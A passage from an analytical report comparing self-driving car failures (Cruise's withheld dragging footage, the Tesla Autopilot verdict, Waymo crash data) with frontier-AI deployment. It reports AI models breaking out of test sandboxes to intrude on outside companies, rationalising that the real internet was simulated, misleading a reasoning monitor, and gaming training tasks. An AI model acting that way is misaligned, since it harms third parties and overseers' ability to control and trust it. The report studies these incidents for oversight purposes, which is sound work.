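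Companies may also worry that a new restriction will look like an admission that the old product was defective. NHTSA asked Tesla to state whether it would file a recall for each change related to the visibility problem, and to justify any decision not to. The agency has good reason to ask, because manufacturers must report defects, but its question can turn an update meant to make cars safer into a dispute about the version it replaced.

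In the Florida case, the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings argued that the December 2023 Autopilot recall would probably have prevented the crash, because its stricter rules would probably have suspended the driver's use of Autopilot. Tesla argued that the recall was inadmissible. Even without it, the judge found enough evidence for the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla had refused to restrict Autopilot to certain roads after the NTSB recommended it in 2017. Developers' fear of admitting a defect is therefore understandable, but in this case the lack of a restriction also hurt Tesla in court.

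### How Cruise expanded, and what it left out

Restricting deployment would have put fewer Cruise cars on the road and slowed the company's growth. General Motors, which owned Cruise, told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. On August 10, 2023, California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed.

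That November, Mickle, Metz and Lu reported in the New York Times article *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. The insiders spoke after a serious crash, so their account needs support from documents written before it.

In *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (2023), Sam Biddle of The Intercept described internal safety materials he had obtained, including a warning that Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children. After simulating encounters with children, Cruise's staff couldn't rule out that a driverless car would hit one. The cars also had trouble detecting large holes at construction sites. Cruise estimated that its fleet would drive into an empty pit about once a year and into one with people in it about once every four years.

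Cruise replied that its driverless cars had always performed better than a typical human driver and that it kept working to reduce new risks. If Biddle's account is right, Cruise had listed these weaknesses, estimated how often they would matter and kept the cars on the road. The reported documents don't show whether anyone at Cruise proposed a restriction, or whether its wish to expand was the deciding factor.

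The crash that ended Cruise's service had a different cause. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

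Pulling out of traffic makes sense after a minor collision with another car, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking streets. But Exponent, the engineering firm that analyzed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stopped to check. The car's cameras still captured the woman's legs, but its software failed to classify or track her. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

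The next day, Cruise staff met with city, state and NHTSA officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when the meetings began. Staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists a video that ended before it happened.

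Cruise paid for Quinn Emanuel's review, but its conclusions were harsh. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. It said Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. The evidence the firm had seen did not establish that they meant to deceive regulators.

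California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company halted driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

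The two fines totaled $2 million, a trivial sum for a project of that size. Losing the permits did much more damage. The threat of having its service stopped influences a company's decisions much more than the threat of a fine, but it also gives staff a reason to play down a crash.

### Who pays for a crash

A company that restricts deployment bears most of the cost, though its customers lose some convenience. The losses from a crash fall first on the injured and their families, then on the driver and the driver's insurer. The manufacturer pays only if someone can force it to, and Fortune (2025) reported that until August 2025, lawsuits against Tesla over such crashes had mostly been dismissed or settled.

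Benavides v. Tesla produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

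According to the facts in the pretrial order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and didn't brake, so the failure seems to have come after detection.

The order also adds to the evidence that Tesla's software could distinguish road types. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on roads that weren't highways or limited-access roads, a limit McGee had overridden with the accelerator. Tesla still let drivers turn on Autosteer on those roads.

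McGee's Tesla had also recorded his inattention, and Autopilot had locked him out for it 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. It had locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

Tesla had strong arguments too. McGee admitted that he was looking down and knew he was responsible for driving safely. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot wouldn't have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and Cummings conceded he might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

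The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, without explaining its reasons. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and had monitored drivers poorly. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as a sign that jurors agreed. Evidence about Tesla's handling of the crash data may also have influenced them. Tesla had earlier failed to produce some of that data, which the company called an unintentional mistake, according to Fortune.

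Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the award against Tesla was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and in Florida car-defect cases they require a reckless disregard for human life. Tesla denies showing such disregard. It relies partly on Tesla v. Banner, in which a Florida appeals court ruled earlier in 2025 against punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. That court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and compliant with industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom declined to follow Banner because she had more evidence, including evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

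The award changes a company's financial calculation. Tesla's 33 percent share came to $42.6 million, so the jury valued the victims' total harm at about $129 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would pay a third of the harm in a case it lost, and nothing in cases it won or that nobody brought. With them, it would pay $243 million, almost twice the harm. Its average payment would equal the harm only if it lost this way in about half of comparable crashes and paid nothing in the rest.

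Tesla says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against it. That would cut the total award to about $170 million, and Tesla would then have to lose in about three-quarters of comparable crashes to pay as much, on average, as those crashes cost other people. With or without the cap, Tesla has so far lost much less often than it would need to for the amounts to match, so even a huge verdict may leave a company paying less than the average cost of its crashes to others. These figures leave out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation.

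Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or apply the cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The same article reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems had stalled in March. Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was still urging the court in November to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness.

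*Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) summarizes a brief in which business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the business groups has an interest in the outcome, replies that liability creates an incentive to build "better, safer products", in the words of *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026).

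The business groups have a point that if damages were high and certain enough, a company might restrict a system that was saving lives. The dollar figures don't capture this risk. A company pays for some of the crashes its system contributes to but earns nothing for those it prevents, and nobody sues over a crash that happened because a helpful system was switched off. Tesla's record in court before 2025 suggests that the pressure was instead against restricting systems.

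### What competitors can't learn from redacted reports

A company that publishes how its car crashed lets competitors learn from the crash and gives plaintiffs' lawyers evidence, but gets little in return. Tesla has made heavy use of its right to keep parts of its crash reports confidential.

Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* reports that the narratives in 99.9 percent of Tesla's 3,763 reports contain redactions, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Artvoice is a small outlet and the count needs checking against NHTSA's files, but other reporting is consistent with it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths in which the public record doesn't show whether Autopilot or FSD was on.

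The redactions hide why two Teslas stopped in freeway lanes in October 2025. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* raises the possibility that the cars braked for something that wasn't there, but also notes that the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the system may have stopped the cars as designed. An engineer at another company would need a different test for each explanation and can't tell from the public report which one to write.

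NHTSA receives the full reports, so the redactions don't hide these crashes from the regulator. Tesla can fairly argue that software details have commercial value. Its reasons for redacting almost everything can only be inferred, since a company would do the same to protect trade secrets, avoid bad publicity or hinder lawsuits. Aviation has a partial solution in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976. It publishes them without names so that other airlines can learn from a near miss without knowing whose it was.

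### When a restriction could cost lives

Developers also have a legitimate reason to resist restrictions, because keeping a system off the road leads to more deaths if it is safer than the human drivers it replaces. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modeled, allowing automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

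Waymo has the best evidence that such a system exists. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that, through January 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at 39 to 99 percent, because such crashes are rare. If Waymo's cars had two where human drivers would have had 13, for example, the reduction would be 85 percent. Waymo's figures through September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, show a 91 percent reduction.

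Waymo employees wrote the study, and the comparison depends on how they estimated the human rate. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, so researchers must adjust for them. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

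The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that it's too early to know whether driverless cars reduce deaths. The arithmetic supported his argument in 2025. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have crashes that kill about 1.6 people over 127 million miles. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 20 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

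A driverless system that is much safer than human drivers on average may still need to be restricted in one condition. In a hypothetical example, driverless cars have one injury crash per million miles in ordinary driving, compared with four for human drivers. On flooded streets and in closed lanes, which make up 2 percent of the miles, the driverless cars have 20 per million and human drivers have five.

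| Policy | Injury crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| People drive everywhere | 402 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | 138 |
| Driverless cars, except in the 2 percent | 108 |

Banning the cars would cause 264 extra crashes, while keeping them out of the 2 percent would prevent 30. The argument about lives is therefore a strong reason not to ban the cars, but hardly a reason to avoid a narrow limit. It is stronger when a company can't identify the dangerous condition precisely. California's order of November 2026 took Waymo off all the state's freeways because of closed lanes, and some passengers presumably took the freeway with human drivers instead.

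Waymo's results are very weak evidence about Autopilot, FSD or BlueCruise. Waymo's software does all the driving, so its crash rate measures the software alone, while a Level 2 car's crash rate measures the software and the driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch on a Level 2 system, often on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs made a similar criticism of Tesla's published safety report, saying that it didn't represent the true crash rates of Autopilot users compared with other drivers.

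A restriction also takes less away from a Level 2 car. If Tesla had blocked Autosteer on Card Sound Road, McGee would have been steering a car that still had automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The block would increase deaths only if steering assistance prevented crashes that those functions and an ordinary driver don't, and the 2024 insurance study of Nissans and BMWs found no such benefit.

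## What does this record imply for deploying frontier AI?

Frontier AI is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on computers without a person approving each one. Two American specialists in automated driving have argued that the car industry's failures hold lessons for AI more widely.

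### The published comparisons

Mary "Missy" Cummings drew lessons for AI from self-driving cars in July 2023, after working as NHTSA's senior safety advisor and before serving as an expert for the plaintiffs in the Florida case against Tesla. In her IEEE Spectrum essay *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that driving software and language models both work by statistical guessing, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict and go out of date as the world changes. She wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits to match, but opposed a ban or even a pause. In her slides for *Deploying AI*, she applied the same lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

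Some of her evidence is weak. She attributed the Cruise bus crash to an outdated model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Cruise's recall report instead attributed it to a recent software release that mishandled the bus's hidden front section, which is a reason to test updates more widely. Her remark that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you is also out of date, because language models now act on real computer systems. Her case for outside limits is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the software works.

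In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Philip Koopman said that the lessons of robotaxis "apply way past Robotaxis", but he was talking about embodied AI, meaning machine learning inside a physical machine. His examples at a June 2026 conference were robotaxis, medical devices and household robots (James, 2026). One of his arguments also applies to AI outside physical machines. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman wrote that each time a fleet grows tenfold, a new batch of quirks becomes a problem. A developer that runs a model a million times will likewise see failures that never appeared in the first thousand runs.

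Another comparison is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced to a pattern she named "normalization of deviance". NASA kept finding damage to the rubber seals in its rocket boosters, reviewed it, accepted it and flew again. Each time, reviewers judged the damage against what they had accepted before, so the limit shifted without anyone deciding to change it.

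*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Companies can get used to shipping products that are vulnerable to such attacks as long as none causes a widely reported loss. Uneventful Autopilot trips through intersections could have had the same effect at Tesla, though no public document shows that they did.

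### One contractor and several developers

Security tests in 2026 produced a documented pattern on which to try the comparison. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organizations in six of them.

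The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The contractor Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew about this.

Meta and Google also used Irregular and later confirmed similar intrusions. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". ComplexDiscovery links Irregular to an OpenAI incident separate from the one at Hugging Face.

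| Developer | When the intrusions happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who reported it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Meta | By late July 2026 | Late July or earlier | August 5 | The Information |
| Google | May 2026 | Late July or earlier | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |

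The late-July dates come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which reports that Irregular notified all the affected labs at that time.

The open connection wasn't a case of recurrence by the definition used for driving, because no developer reported it until late July, after all the intrusions in the table. It is closer to the case of the two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup minutes apart. Counting the three developers as independent failures would also be misleading, because they shared a supplier and, by Irregular's account, a fault.

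The fault was still foreseeable. An engineer could have written a test to confirm that the environment was isolated, and Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand would have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration.

But an open connection causes harm only if the model misuses it. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. It revised that judgment in September, when it disclosed the fourth incident. It had found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic called biased reasoning. It had also found that Claude was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task, which it called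 recklessness. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviors in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. So although the open connection was new, the behavior had recurred in a more severe form at the same developer.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute also suggest that the behavior doesn't depend on a misconfiguration. The institute had deliberately turned internet access on, and agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions, ComplexDiscovery reports. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions. Proper isolation would have prevented the intrusions in Irregular's tests, but it wouldn't have changed how the models behave when they have internet access.

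Vaughan's idea fits this behavior better than it fits the open connection, because an organization can only get used to a warning it has received. The milder examples in Anthropic's system cards resemble NASA's damaged seals. Showing that Anthropic had normalized them would require comparing what it accepted at each release and finding that its standard had become less strict.

Google's explanation resembles the one Anthropic revised. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had misidentified the outside websites as part of the test. Google added that Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that the company didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. That is reassuring only if Gemini stops reliably. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued its attack in most of the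 reruns that Anthropic started from different points in the episode. Google could publish similar reruns to support its claim.

### How far the four explanations carry over

The first explanation for the driving failures, incomplete hazard lists, fits Anthropic's account well. Before release, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. In a test it has since built, Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the July disclosures, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. If a model fails 30 percent of the time, nine independent runs have a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem, whereas a robotaxi company may need millions of miles to find a rare one. Anthropic could have found this problem with little testing if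 someone had thought of the scenario.

The comparison is weaker on the range of tasks. A general-purpose model may write software and answer medical questions, so its developer has no equivalent of the scene catalogs that driving engineers work from.

Human oversight was also weaker than it looked. The intrusions happened during runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic generally used automated review afterward on only a sample of such transcripts. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In a follow-up letter, written when the earliest known incident was from April, Representative Casar's office complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the failures.

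People were also supposed to check problems flagged in Anthropic's training exercises, but Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman warned that having people "assist" a machine may leave neither its designer nor its operator accountable for harm.

Unlike a driver, however, monitoring software doesn't get tired, and it can block an action before the model takes it, as some of Anthropic's monitors do. But another of its monitors, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Low sun can impair a car's road camera and its driver monitoring at once, but an AI model's own reasoning can also mislead the software monitoring it.

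The third explanation was that manufacturers stated limits without enforcing them. Telling Claude that it had no internet access was like printing a limit in an owner's manual. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a longer lapse, in which filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

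The comparison between cars and AI fails here because the people testing the limits have different aims. A driver who uses Autosteer on an unsuitable road usually just wants to get somewhere, but someone who wants a weapon may keep looking for a gap in a model's filters. A filter's average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well it will withstand an adversary. Developers do have one advantage over carmakers when a model runs on their own servers, because they can apply a new limit to every user at once.

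Commercial pressure is harder to establish. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was also preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

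METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic put revenue ahead of safety, just as Tesla's subscription income doesn't show that Tesla did.

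AI developers can also give a reason for secrecy that carmakers can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material commercially sensitive, but also argued that publishing it could show others how to speed up AI development. Publishing crash details carries no such risk. Outsiders can't easily judge McCandlish's argument because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

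### Pauses and a shelved release

Several decisions in 2026 are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the driving record. On that reading, AI developers will leave known failures in place, as Tesla did when it kept Autosteer available on roads with intersections.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and it later paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, according to Nolan (2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

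Anthropic had also slowed some of its work before any of the intrusions became public. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for problems. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams paused most new features.

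These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably reduced their revenue. The shelved release is the most relevant to the driving cases because the company kept a product with a known weakness from customers, which neither Tesla nor Ford did before their fatal crashes. But the companies chose when to stop and when to resume, and most of what is known about the pauses comes from them. A company can also miss the problem during a pause. Anthropic wrote that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where all four intrusions happened.

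### Reports, recalls and investigators

NHTSA's order gives companies five days to report a serious crash, but Google had known about the Gemini intrusions for at least seven weeks before the public learned of them from a newspaper. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google had notified authorities, but other developers don't see such notices and so can't learn from them.

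Reporting also has limits, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If Anthropic had detected the January intrusion at once and warned the other labs, the later intrusions might not have happened, but a reporting rule without better monitoring wouldn't have helped. AI developers can search transcripts for incidents they missed, whereas carmakers such as Ford couldn't identify most crashes from their cars' data. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar or worse severity.

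Public counts of AI incidents are much poorer. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor, but its entry on the Claude intrusions, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), carries an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to the company, questioning its safeguards and containment (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta hadn't released a full incident report when EDRM (2026) reviewed the case in August.

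METR comes closest to filling the NTSB's role. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four intrusions over an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. The NTSB can subpoena records and publish its findings without a manufacturer's permission, but METR depends on companies for access, so a developer that expects a harsh review can decline to invite one.

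A developer can take down a model on its own servers within minutes, faster than any car recall. But it can't recall a model whose files it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. No American agency has recall powers over AI models comparable to NHTSA's over cars.

New laws fill some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

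California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer. An intrusion during a security test would probably not qualify if it injured nobody. By contrast, a driverless car's crash falls under NHTSA's five-day rule if a vehicle is towed.
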